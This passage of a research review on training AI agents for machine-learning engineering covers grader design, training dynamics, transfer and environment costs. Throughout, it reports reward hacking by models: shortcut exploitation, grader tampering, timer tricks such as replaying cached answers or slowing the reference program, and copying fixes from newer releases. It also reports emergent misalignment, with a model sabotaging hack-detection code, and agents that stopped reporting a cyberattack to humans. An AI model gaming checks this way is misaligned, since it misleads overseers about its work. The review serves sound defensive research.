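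The request also asked why the classifier got worse, and only a rubric can grade a written explanation. A criterion such as "mentions the lost label corrections" would reward a report that lists every possible cause. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness in rubrics that reward completeness. The rubric should instead require the report to name one main cause and get it right.

### How models game machine-learning tasks

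Researchers have to separate reward hacking from honest failure in order to count it. *OWE-Bench* (2026) counts an exploit only when an agent runs commands that make its purpose clear, such as commands that change the scoring program or recover hidden answers. It doesn't require the agent to state an intention, because much more of the reasoning is visible in some models than in others.

ML tasks allow hacks that ordinary coding tasks don't, because the data can contain a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven frontier agents three small prediction tasks, each with a planted shortcut. In one, the same people or devices appeared in both the training and the test data, so an agent could look up their answers instead of predicting them. In another, test rows had near-copies in the training data. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so any consistent score above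 50% had to come from fitting the test labels. A hidden test set without the shortcut then showed which agents had used it.

The agents' final solutions exploited the shortcut in 57.1% of judgements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, at 20.8%. Across all agents, the rate was 82.5% when the training and test data shared people or devices, but only 16.3% when there was nothing to learn. An added warning against such shortcuts lowered the average rate by only about six percentage points. In about a third of the runs in which it cheated, Claude Sonnet 4.6 explicitly questioned its own method but still submitted the result.

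Some of this behaviour is arguably just following instructions. Without the added warning, the instructions said that the goal was simply the best score, and a Kaggle competitor might well use the same shortcut. That explanation is much weaker for the runs with the warning, where the rate was still 54%. The reason for the shortcut also matters little in training, because a grader that uses the public score would reinforce it either way.

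Agents can also tamper with the grader or read the answers. In *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026), scripted attacks on ML tasks did both. Moving the scoring program out of the agent's reach stopped only the tampering, and blocking access to test data stopped only the leaks, so both defences were needed to stop every attack. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks it used could expose solutions through a project's stored history or a web search.

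In kernel tasks, agents often game the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* describes agents that hid work in background threads or in queues of chip operations that the timer didn't track, saved an answer during the correctness check and replayed it during the speed test, or altered the timing program itself. Its defences include fresh random inputs for every check and a test for changes to the timer. In other cases, the model writes a kernel that does nothing useful. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists kernels that only copied their input, kernels whose output the program ignored, and kernels that never ran. To guard against this kind of gaming, *Dr. Kernel* (2026) marks a solution as wrong unless its own kernel actually runs.

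### Checking a grader before training

The cheapest check is to run the grader on two known cases. *UI-Mate* (2026), a report from Tencent on agents that operate computers, states it as a condition that every training task must meet:

R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

where R is the grader, E₀ the untouched starting state and E* the finished state of a reference solution. A task that fails the first condition rewards doing nothing, and one that fails the second is either broken or impossible. With a noisy metric, an untouched project will often score slightly above or below 0, which is another reason for the 90% threshold in the classifier task.

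These two cases can't reveal a mistake that the reference solution and the grader share. *UI-Mate* therefore adds a plausible but wrong result, which the grader must reject, and a valid result reached by a different route, which it must accept. For the classifier, the wrong result could be the larger model trained on faulty labels, and the valid one could be a repair that replaces the data script. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of engineering software, also decides which examples should pass before running the grader, and has a second person review those decisions without seeing the grader's verdicts.

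Adversarial review goes further by paying someone, or instructing a model, to cheat. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%, without seeing the graders' code.

Zhong and colleagues then automated the repairs. One model, the hacker, looks for an exploit and is allowed to read the grader's code. A second, the fixer, changes the grader to block the exploit. A third, the solver, attempts the task without using exploits, and the change is kept only if the solver still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. On KernelBench, a set of kernel tasks, this cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62% to 0%. On Terminal-Bench it cut the rate only from 50% to 39%. One reason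 is probably that KernelBench tasks all share one grader, so a single repair protects every task, while each Terminal-Bench task has its own tests.

The solver has to be real. To save computing time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues replaced it with a stored reference solution, and the fixer blocked a legitimate way of loading code that the reference didn't use. A grader can therefore block every known exploit and still reject more valid work than it did before.

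### Reward hacking as a matter of training dynamics

A loophole doesn't determine how fast a model will learn to use it. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) argues that hacking also depends on the competition between rewards during training. Its researchers had a model with one billion weights write short texts that met visible rules, such as a set number of sentences. They secretly added a reward for using an unrelated word such as "silver":

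reward = (1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score

where w is the weight of the hidden part. Nobody told the model about the word.

Hidden words that were rare at first still became common. In a version where the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, "midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories at first and in half of them after 18 training steps. "Tuesday" rose from 0.16% to almost 48% by step 100. The speed of the increase also varied with the difficulty of the visible task. The hidden word reached 50% after 38 steps when the model had to meet every rule at once and almost never could, after 47 to 51 steps when the rules were so easy that the model always met them, and after 58 to 77 steps when the visible score could improve gradually.

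This pattern follows from how GRPO computes updates. If every attempt in a group gets the same visible score, only differences in the hidden reward affect the update. Tasks of medium difficulty teach well because visible scores vary between attempts, and they protect against hacking for the same reason. A careless fix can therefore make hacking worse. A new rule that banned the letter "v", and with it the word "silver", sped up the hack because it made the visible score harder to raise.

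These results come from a tiny model and an artificial hack. Writing "silver" takes no ingenuity, unlike inventing a timer exploit. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, found much slower learning in a more realistic setting, described in *Investigating reward hacking*. It built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable grader and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen 3 models on them. Unless the instructions asked for hacks, the models learned to hack very slowly or not at all. Some of the apparent hacks were honest but faulty programs that passed weak tests.

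Models trained on some exploits also differ in how readily they use others. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25% and Qwen used less than 5%. An exploitable environment that did one model no harm may still harm another.

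### Effects beyond the task

A hack learned in one environment can change a model's behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through either invented documents or its instructions, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production RL that they knew were vulnerable.

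The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also became misaligned in ways they had not trained. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats but not when it acted as an agent.

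Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, making the safety training more varied, and *inoculation prompting*. The last, which was the most surprising, involves telling the model in its training instructions that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still hacked in over 99% of attempts, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75–90%, presumably because it no longer learned to connect cheating with being a system that breaks rules.

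The experiment shows that a false pass can do more harm than wasting a task. It doesn't show how often this happens in normal training, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the hacks and chose environments with known weaknesses. Inoculation leaves an employer with a model that cheats, so it can't replace a sound grader for teaching ML engineering.

### Whether better models need better graders

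Some evidence suggests that robust rewards are becoming less necessary. Barber and Denain wrote in January 2026 that models had become less prone to hacking over the previous year. Laguna's makers found no significant hacking in their own models' runs after removing the leaked solutions from their benchmarks. Better models can also help write graders. Zhong and colleagues' loop ran on Gemini 3 Flash, yet its defences reduced the hacking success rate of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.7 on KernelBench from 61% to 0%.

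But a more capable model can also find exploits that a weaker one would miss. EleutherAI dropped its smallest model from the study partly because that model could not find many of the hacks. In one kernel task, the grader calculated speed-up by dividing the reference program's time by the new kernel's time. Zhong and colleagues' hacker slowed down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. No model found this trick in 49 attempts without access to the grader's code, but a model that guessed how the grader worked could still use it. METR concluded in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that had misbehaved during an evaluation were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

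Good behaviour can't replace good graders, because rare cheating matters more in training than in a finished model. A user may never notice a model that cheats once in a thousand attempts. But a training step with 256 tasks and 16 attempts at each would contain about four such cheats, and if they outscore the honest attempts, the algorithm will make them more common. A well-behaved model starts with a lower rate of cheating, which delays the problem, but the rate will still rise if the grader keeps rewarding the cheats.

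Sound graders are easier to build for ML engineering than for most fields, because developers can hold back fresh data, repeat training runs and compare running times with physical limits. These methods are of little help in grading a research plan or the choice of what to study next, which is usually done by a model with a rubric. Those are also the tasks on which METR's staff found the models' judgement weakest.

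## Does training on environments make models better at machine-learning engineering?

Realistic environments with sound graders are worth building only if practice in them makes a model better at ML engineering. Published experiments give strong evidence that models improve on the tasks they trained on, and moderate evidence that they improve on similar tasks they have never seen, such as new Kaggle competitions. There is almost no direct evidence about whether they improve at the work an employer would give them, which often starts with a vague request and somebody else's code. Models would have to improve at that work for Preference Model's remedy to fix the brittleness Preference Model described in April.

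### Practice on a single competition

Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, asked whether a small model that learns from its attempts can beat much larger models that don't. They trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion weights, on each of 12 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. They chose competitions in which the model could produce a valid entry at least occasionally before training, because otherwise it would have had nothing to learn from. Training took one to three days per competition on eight GPUs.

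The comparison models were Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, whose weights stayed fixed. They ran in AIDE, a scaffold (a program that organises a model's work) that has the model write and refine many solutions and saves the best. Llama and Claude had 24 hours per competition, and GPT-4o had 100. The table gives averages over three runs. For the trained model, the score for each run is that of the best of 128 programs the model wrote after training.

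| Competition | Small model before training | Small model after training | Best of the larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Higher is better* | | | |
| Detecting insults in comments | 0.870 | 0.895 | No valid entry |
| Grading student essays | 0.331 | 0.746 | 0.794 |
| Predicting which requests for free pizza succeed | 0.589 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| Finding the phrase that carries a tweet's sentiment | 0.027 | 0.596 | 0.448 |
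| Artificial table of data, May 2022 | 0.787 | 0.913 | 0.939 |
| Artificial table of data, December 2021 | 0.827 | 0.951 | 0.957 |
| Matching phrases in patents | 0.065 | 0.527 | 0.805 |
| Recognising plant diseases in photos | 0.628 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| *Lower is better* | | | |
| Identifying plants from their leaves | 0.884 | 0.124 | 0.436 |
| Predicting properties of transparent conductors | 0.178 | 0.059 | 0.072 |
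| Identifying the authors of horror stories | 0.596 | 0.404 | 0.487 |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 11.48 | 1.081 | 1.269 |

Training improved the small model's score in every competition. Yang and colleagues count eight wins over the larger models. But by the scores in the table, the trained model beat all three rivals in seven competitions, one of them because no rival produced a valid entry. Compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone, it won nine. Its average improvement over Claude was 22%, but individual results ranged from a 72% lower error at identifying leaves to a 35% lower score at matching patent phrases.

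The comparison also favours the small model. Its reward was the score on the competition's held-out data, so it had days of feedback from the same test that Yang and colleagues used to judge it. The larger models saw no test scores and relied on validation data. Picking the best of 128 programs by test score also adds some luck. With the best of only eight, the pizza score falls from 0.663 to 0.621, below Claude's 0.627 and GPT-4o's 0.638. A second hidden test set would have shown how much of the improvement carries over to new data.

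Yang and colleagues trained each copy of the model on one competition and tested it only on that competition, so all of these gains are on the training tasks. In their September 2025 preprint, they left it to future research to test whether training one model on many tasks makes it better at new ones. Their method can't show that practice makes a model a better engineer, but a company with a single valuable and measurable problem might still want to use it to search for a good program.

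### Slow programs and broken ones

Yang and colleagues ran into two problems that other developers training models on ML tasks are likely to face. One was a bias towards fast programs. In the pizza competition, ordinary training led the model to write faster and faster programs until it settled on logistic regression, a simple statistical method. This ran in under a second and scored 0.64, compared with 0.65 for a slower method.

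The bias comes from the way training systems keep their chips busy. The system starts more programs than it needs and updates the model as soon as enough of them have finished, so slow programs often miss the update. Yang and colleagues approximate the number of finished runs of a program x as

n(x) ≈ π(x) × T / Δt(x)

where π(x) is the probability that the model writes x, Δt(x) is the program's running time and T is the length of the training period. If the model writes two programs equally often and one takes 100 times as long, the slow one gets a hundredth as many updates. Their *duration-aware* update multiplies each run's contribution by its running time:

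Δt(x) × n(x) ≈ π(x) × T

The running time cancels, and both programs count equally. In practice, Yang and colleagues also divide by the average running time in the batch to prevent very large updates.

This correction raised the best scores by an average of 3.85%. In one example, the model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.67 when it switched from logistic regression to gradient boosting, a slower method that combines many small decision trees. Its programs still got faster during training, partly because good programs tend to be fast. The correction can't help a program that always runs out of time, because there is no result to reweight.

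The other problem is that the score doesn't distinguish a nearly correct program from a hopeless one. A program that trains a good classifier but saves its predictions in the wrong folder gets the same score as one that can't open the data. In the tweet competition, the model ended up writing a program that used no machine learning and instead searched the test text for phrases using the competition's scoring formula.

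To give partial credit, Yang and colleagues had a frozen copy of the original Qwen model add print statements to each program, marking up to seven milestones such as loading the data or finishing training. A complete failure scores −10, each printed message adds 0.1, and a valid entry gets its real score, usually between −1 and 1. A broken program can therefore reach −9.3 at most, so the model gains far more from a valid entry than from printing messages. Using a frozen copy makes it harder for the model in training to learn to print the messages without doing the work, although Yang and colleagues warn it still could.

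Partial credit improved the best solutions by 22%, nearly six times the effect of the duration-aware update. This suggests that much of the small model's progress came from learning to write programs that run. Asking the model to improve an earlier program in half of its attempts added another 8% on average. On the leaves task, this step cut the error from 0.469 to 0.124, and without it the trained model would have lost to Claude. Fine-tuning the model on its own best programs was much less effective than reinforcement learning, and on the pizza task it raised the score from 0.60 to 0.62 at most, which is well within the noise.

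### Competitions the model has never seen

In *AceGRPO*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a model on competitions it had not been trained on. They trained the 30-billion-weight model on 134 competitions, after removing any that overlapped with MLE-bench, and tested it on MLE-bench-lite, a set of 22 of the benchmark's easier competitions.

Full attempts at a competition take too long for large-scale training, so Cai and colleagues trained the model one step at a time. At each step, the model receives the task description, the current program and the results so far, and writes one new version of the program. That version becomes a starting point for later training, as a debugging task if it crashes or an improvement task if it works. Each run therefore produces both a model update and a new task, so the supply of tasks runs out more slowly.

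To choose among these starting points, the algorithm computes a priority from the latest group of attempts:

priority = σ × (1 − μ)

where μ is the average reward and σ the standard deviation. The priority is zero if every attempt earned the same, and low if the model already does nearly as well as possible. It works as a continuously updated version of the difficulty filters that other developers apply before training.

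The reward for a valid program combines its standing against human competitors with its improvement over the previous version:

R = (1 − α) × s + α × (s − s_prev) / (1 − s_prev)

Here s is the share of competitors the program beats, s_prev is the share the previous version beat, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The improvement term is zero if the new version is worse. If a program goes from beating 60% of competitors to beating 80%, it closes half of the gap to 100%, so its improvement term is 0.5.

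Training on single steps doesn't reward a step that only gathers information. In the classifier task described earlier, the decisive step is to compare a few messages with their labels, which doesn't improve any score by itself. A model trained this way might learn to keep changing the program when it should be looking for the cause of the problem.

The trained model submitted a valid entry every time. Cai and colleagues report that its medal rate (the share of attempts that would have won a Kaggle medal) was 24.25% above the untrained model's and 12.13% above that of DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger open model. Some of that gain may come from having fewer crashes and badly formatted files, which is useful but is little evidence of skill at machine learning.

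Zhou and colleagues tested a larger shift, from invented tasks to real ones. They used language models to create tiny training tasks by reducing a real task to its mathematical structure and applying that structure to a new subject. A task about animal photos might become one about damaged roads, in which the share of edge pixels in a picture, with some blur added, determines how bad the damage is. The rewards included credit for passing a series of thresholds set by simple baseline methods.

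Zhou and colleagues trained three models with 8, 14 and 30 billion parameters. On MLE-bench-lite, the models' medal rates were 20.3% to 66.9% higher than with supervised fine-tuning. These gains are relative, so a rise from 10% to 12% of attempts would count as 20%. The benchmark has 22 competitions, so a few medals make a large difference to the rate. The training tasks also keep the structure of real ones, so they may resemble the test more than their different subjects suggest.

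They also tested their models on MLE-Dojo with scaffolds that the models had not trained in, and scores were up to 32.4% higher. A new scaffold changes the tools and the form of the feedback but not the ML problem, so this is close to a test of brittleness in the strict sense. Zhou and colleagues observed that the same model can perform very differently in different scaffolds, which is itself a sign of brittleness. The higher scores show that skills from training carried over to unfamiliar scaffolds, but they don't show that the gaps between scaffolds narrowed.

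Together, these two studies are reasonable evidence that training on some ML competitions improves performance on others. Two separate teams found this effect using different kinds of training tasks. Prior exposure to published Kaggle solutions can't easily explain the gain, because the untrained models had the same exposure. But training may have made the models better at recalling those solutions. Testing them on competitions newer than the models would rule that out.

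Other projects use similar material. *MLExpert* (2026) and *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describe systems that turn finished Kaggle competitions into tasks with hidden test data. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) generates tasks around public datasets and gives the model a working baseline program to improve, which is closer to taking over a colleague's project. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) proposes replacing slow runs with a model that predicts their results, which saves time but introduces a new grader whose errors the agent could exploit. All of these projects rely on a clear goal and a numerical score.

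### Variety in training

Kaggle competitions resemble one another too much to show whether a wider range of environments would help a model with unfamiliar work. The cleanest test of that uses puzzles. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand that each generate endless problems at adjustable difficulty and check the answers. The problems include sorting a list of numbers, solving a Sudoku, finding an integral, and tracing a path that visits every point in a network once. The model can't run code, so it has to reason its way to the answer.

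Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing, with 50 problems from each. From the rest, they made training sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, each containing all the smaller sets. They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights on each set, using the same training setup. Performance on the 50 unseen environments rose consistently as the training set grew, for every type of model.

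A single environment already supplies unlimited problems, so models trained on the smaller sets must have done worse because they had less variety, not too little practice material. The experiments by He, Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. However, Zeng and colleagues used only one selection of environments at each size, so an unusually unhelpful single environment could have exaggerated the first gain. The same designers also made both the training and test puzzles.

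A second experiment avoids that last problem by using outside benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues took ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on about 136,000 problems. They trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 GPU-hours, and its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic rose by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing to train it on the original problems instead, for 3,600 GPU-hours, raised the score by only 0.49 points.

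Adjustable difficulty accounts for part of the benefit. Each environment moved to a harder level once the model solved 90% of the problems at its current highest level. After 400 training steps, the models had reached level 12 in some environments and were still at level 0 in others. Training on the same 256 environments with difficulty spread evenly from 0 to 20 gave worse results, even though that range covered every level the models had reached. A developer who bought 256 environments without matching their difficulty to the model might see a smaller gain.

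The puzzles support the general principle that varied practice carries over better than repetitive practice, but they aren't ML work. Solving a Sudoku takes little outside knowledge, while an engineer's skill depends heavily on particular libraries, chips and kinds of data. The puzzles also don't show how many kinds of ML task a model would need to train on before it could handle a new one.

### A larger model and 147 environments

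The broadest published training run comes from General Reasoning, a company that builds environments. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion weights, 12 billion of them active at a time, in 147 environments. Some were public, but General Reasoning built most of the 147 itself, including many in quantitative finance, scientific research and machine learning. The model usually worked as an organisation, in which one copy acted as chief executive and could hire up to eight others. All of them shared the same reward.

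The environments contained about 2.2 million tasks, 85% of them in science and education. The training run used 30,509 tasks, or 1.4% of the total. An automatic curriculum favoured environments in which the model's rewards were changing. Over 200 training steps, the model's average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, and its score improved on 12 of them.

No benchmark in the set is specifically about ML engineering. The closest is EdgeBench, which has open-ended research and engineering problems that can run for 12 hours and scores the best result so far. The model's average score rose from 8.1% to 18.9%. A single agent did about as well as a team of nine, so the gain doesn't depend on teamwork at test time. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia trained from the same base model, scored 11.9% alone and 14.0% as a team.

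This is the best sign so far that training in many environments helps with long technical projects outside the training set. But Zarov and colleagues did not train a comparison model on fewer environments, or one without the ML tasks, so we can't tell which part of the training helped. Some of the improvement may come from practice with the company's own tools for organisations of agents. When Zarov and colleagues ran Nemotron 3 Super and another model, Inkling Small, in the same system, each scored lower as an organisation than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks.

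Some of the effects that carried over from training were unwelcome. Zarov and colleagues also placed their agents in staged situations, including one in which other agents urged them to join a cyberattack. The agents refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which any agent reported the attack to the humans in charge fell from 77% at step 50 to between 0% and 3% from step 150 onwards. Nobody had trained the model to stay silent. Zarov and colleagues suspect that it stopped reporting because no environment rewarded reports to outsiders, but they did not test this.

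### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments use models far weaker than the ones Preference Model wants to improve. The frontier models used for comparison in the study by Yang and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, date from 2024. Even the model in *Avalon-M1* was trained with several orders of magnitude less reinforcement learning than a frontier model, by its makers' estimate.

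The problems in the training process probably carry over to frontier models, because they come from the algorithm and the nature of ML tasks. If a training system drops slow programs, it will push a frontier model towards fast ones too. A task on which every attempt gets the same score is useless for training a model of any size.

The gains may not be as large for frontier models. A model with three billion weights can improve a great deal by learning to load a file correctly, which a frontier model already does. Many competitions that suit the small model would be too easy to teach a frontier model anything. Claude Opus 5.5 already repairs nearly every project with a single planted fault, so a frontier developer would need much harder tasks to see an effect.

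The experiment with ProRL-1.5B-v2 is informative despite its small size because the model had already learned what it could from a large set of problems. Frontier developers who complain about scarce environments are in the same position. New kinds of environment helped the model far more than extra compute on old problems did. It is unknown whether a much larger model would benefit as much. It might gain less because it has already seen more variety, or more because it is better at spotting what different tasks have in common.

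### Real machine-learning work

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a model on ML environments and then tests it on requests from real projects. Evidence from frontier models suggests that skills don't transfer evenly across tasks. OpenAI's uneven success rates across types of ML work and the lack of a speed-up on WeirdML both fit the idea that models improve mainly at the kinds of tasks they are trained on, though each could have another cause.

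Competitions could even teach models a habit that hurts in real work, because they reward raising the score. In the classifier task, a larger classifier trained on the faulty labels gets a better validation score than the correct repair. A model trained extensively on competitions might choose the larger classifier, and the published results don't rule this out.

A developer could measure the effect of ML environments directly by training two copies of a model with the same amount of compute. One copy would train on environments with inherited code, vague requests and silent faults, and the other on ordinary coding tasks. Both would then attempt requests from real research projects, such as those in ARE-bench, and reviewers who didn't know which copy had done the work would grade the results.

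The test would need about 200 requests per model to distinguish a pass rate of 50% from one of 40% at the usual threshold of two standard errors, though fewer might be enough if both models attempted the same ones. ARE-bench has 75 requests. If each request took four hours on one GPU, as the classifier task does, testing both models would use 1,600 GPU-hours, more than Zeng and colleagues spent on training ProRL-1.5B-v2 in all 400 of their environments.

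## Why good environments are scarce, and whether models can build them

The third premise is that suitable environments are scarce. In July 2026, Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* announced a free catalogue of about 365,000 tasks for AI agents, with roughly 198,000 in software engineering, 28,600 at the command line and 137,600 in web research. A developer can load any of them for training with one command. Whether the catalogue refutes the premise depends on how many of its tasks involve ML work, have sound graders and are the right difficulty for a frontier model.

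### What the free tasks contain

The catalogue brings together 23 collections, none of them devoted to machine learning. More than a third of the tasks are questions that an agent answers by searching the web. In most of the software tasks, the agent must repair code so that hidden tests pass. Some of those repairs are probably in ML libraries, but fixing one function and running its unit tests is very different from running experiments to find out why a model got worse. Senior SWE-Bench is the collection closest to that kind of work, but it consists of only 50 investigation and design tasks, drawn from 12 projects in real use.

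Free ML tasks exist elsewhere, but in much smaller numbers. MLE-Dojo has just over 200 competitions, RE-Bench has seven problems, and the 6,674 faulty projects in *BuggyMLE* are variations on 222 originals. In an earlier post, Prime Intellect listed NanoGPT speedruns among the environments it was looking for.

Many of the software tasks were also broken at release. Prime Intellect published the results of its checks for five collections. These checks mainly confirm that the reference solution passes and, in some cases, that the untouched project fails. Prime Intellect repeated failed runs up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones.

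| Collection | Tasks before checks | Tasks after checks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (subset) | 4,578 | 4,522 | 99% |
| SWE-Lego (real data) | 4,432 | 4,323 | 98% |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 | 85% |
| Multi-SWE (training set) | 4,703 | 2,232 | 47% |
| SWE-rebench-V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 | 20% |

About half of these 66,000 tasks were kept. The headline total includes all 32,079 tasks in SWE-rebench-V2, but loading that collection gives developers only the 6,275 checked tasks by default. Some of the excluded tasks may be repairable, because Prime Intellect dropped all tasks in programming languages whose containers didn't work.

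A task can pass both checks and still reject correct solutions, because tests written for one particular fix often require incidental details, such as the exact wording of an error message or the name of an internal function.

Filtering for difficulty removes many more tasks. The catalogue lists OpenSWE, a collection of 36,884 tasks. Du and colleagues started their coding experiments with the same number, so they almost certainly used OpenSWE. Only 7% of the tasks passed their filter. A frontier model would need a different selection with fewer easy tasks. Free tasks can still help a strong model. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on a model with about a trillion weights, Xiaomi filtered several public collections, including Prime Intellect's, and added the remaining tasks to its training material.

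### What developers pay

Barber and Denain's January 2026 article gives the fullest public account of prices. It draws on calls or written answers from 18 people at environment start-ups, frontier labs and smaller AI companies. Several of them said a task costs $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, a task involving especially complex software can cost $20,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter, and at $2,000 a task, a $1 million contract buys 500 tasks. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as non-exclusive use.

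The simulated workplace can cost more than the tasks in it. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee cited a figure of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. If a developer writes 300 tasks for the $300,000 copy, it adds about $1,000 to the cost of each task.

The interviewees described quality control as the limit on growth, which could explain why good environments are scarce despite high prices and many sellers. One founder said that experts were fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work was hard. Another said that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality limited revenue. Contractors may also secretly have a language model write their tasks, so someone has to check for that. A researcher at one lab complained about a large number of useless environments, many of them buggy, AI-generated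 copies of websites.

They come mostly from people with something to sell. The article is also almost a year old, and Barber and Denain expected the situation to be quite different within a year.

### Why a cheap task can be expensive to use

The price of a task is only part of its cost, because a developer also pays for every attempt at it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated that cost for the near future. They write for Mechanize, a company that builds environments. They assumed 500,000 tokens per attempt, a price of $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts per training run and five runs that use the same task:

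0.5 million × $15 per million × 64 × 5 = $2,400

The $15 was the price customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4 model. Erdil and colleagues argue that this is the true cost of the computing power, because a developer could have sold it instead. That holds only if customers would have bought the extra capacity. The developer's own expenses are lower than its retail price.

Xiaomi's figures provide a rough check on Erdil and colleagues' estimate of $7.50 per attempt. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on reinforcement learning for its larger model, with 1,568 tasks in each training step and 16 attempts at each task. *MiMo-V2.6* charts 30 steps of the run, so the 16 attempts at a task in one step cost at most about $55, or $3.50 each. The attempts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens, about a quarter of the length that Erdil and colleagues assumed, so their estimate is plausible.

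From this estimate, Erdil and colleagues conclude that developers should pay more for tasks. If a task uses $2,400 of computing power, saving a few hundred dollars on building it makes little sense when the model learns less from the cheaper version. They predicted in August 2025 that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Five months later, the usual price was still $200 to $2,000. Bad tasks do waste a lot of money, as they argue, but a high price doesn't make a task good, since a task that costs almost nothing to produce is just as valuable in training if it passes the same checks.

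### Why machine-learning tasks cost more

In an ordinary coding task, most of the computing power goes into running and training the language model. An ML task also needs computing power for the experiments. Take the message-classifier task from earlier, in which the model has one GPU for four hours, and assume that a GPU costs $2.50 an hour. For 64 attempts, the experiments cost

64 × 4 × $2.50 = $640

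each time training visits the task. The table adds the estimate by Erdil and colleagues for the language model itself, $480 per visit.

| Visits to the task | GPUs for experiments | Language model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $640 | $480 | $1,120 |
| 5 | $3,200 | $2,400 | $5,600 |
| 10 | $6,400 | $4,800 | $11,200 |

After ten visits, the experiments alone have cost more than three times the top of the usual price range for a task. Real costs will vary widely. With 16 attempts per visit, as in Xiaomi's run, GPU time would cost $160 per visit, or less if some attempts finish early or share a GPU. But even $160 is about three times Xiaomi's average total cost per visit.

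The people who write the tasks are also harder to replace. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said that knowledge of the subject matters more than ML skills when writing tasks. In ML engineering, the two are the same. Someone who can invent a believable labeling fault, and knows which misleading clues a competent engineer would see through, could also work at the companies that buy the tasks. This may be one reason labs are building more of their own environments, a trend Barber and Denain describe. The motives they list include direct expertise in fields such as AI research, avoiding suppliers' profit margins, and keeping training priorities secret.

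Checking an ML task also takes longer than checking a coding task. Xiaomi reruns the tests on a coding task eight times to make sure the result is stable, which takes eight minutes if each run takes one. Repeating the classifier's 50-minute training run eight times takes almost seven hours on one GPU. To prove that the task is possible, a second expert solves it without seeing the answer, which may take half a day. The task's author has to repeat much of this after every change to the data or the grader. Measuring the pass rate with 64 attempts costs another $640.

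### How Xiaomi automates construction

AI agents can now do much of this work for ordinary software. *MiMo-V2.6*, published in October 2026, describes one of the most thorough systems.

1. *Find material.* Agents collect code changes from the public site GitHub, along with the problem reports that led to them. Xiaomi also uses everyday requests from its own employees, detailed specifications, and working functions in existing programs. For long tasks, agents keep adding requirements that affect several parts of a project.
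2. *Write the instruction.* If a problem report describes the change well enough, it becomes the instruction. Otherwise a language model writes one from the finished repair and the surrounding code, leaving out details that would give the solution away.
3. *Build the workplace and tests.* Where no tests exist, as with many employees' requests, agents write them. The developers then remove old logs, stored copies of the solution and later versions of the project, and block access to outside networks.
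4. *Compare the tests with the instruction.* A coding agent attempts the task four times. An auditing agent reads the instruction, tests, reference solution and full record of each attempt. It works out what a correct solution requires, judges the four attempts itself, and compares its verdicts with the scores. A passing attempt that it considers wrong suggests that the tests are too weak, while a failing one that it considers right suggests that they are too strict.
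5. *Check stability.* The tests for the bug must fail before the reference repair and pass after it, and the other tests must pass both times. The results must be the same in eight reruns.
6. *Attack the task.* A "hack agent" looks for ways to pass without doing the work, starting from tricks seen in earlier training. The developers close the gaps it finds and run it again until it finds none.

The hack agent found many ways to cheat that the developers had never seen in training, and it kept finding more in repeated rounds. In one, an agent downloads a newer release of the program it is supposed to repair and copies the fix. Xiaomi also monitored for cheating during training and set the reward for confirmed cases to zero. These cases stayed below 2% of attempts. With about 25,000 attempts per step, that could still mean almost 500 cases in a single step, so a task that passes the hack agent's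 testing isn't necessarily safe.

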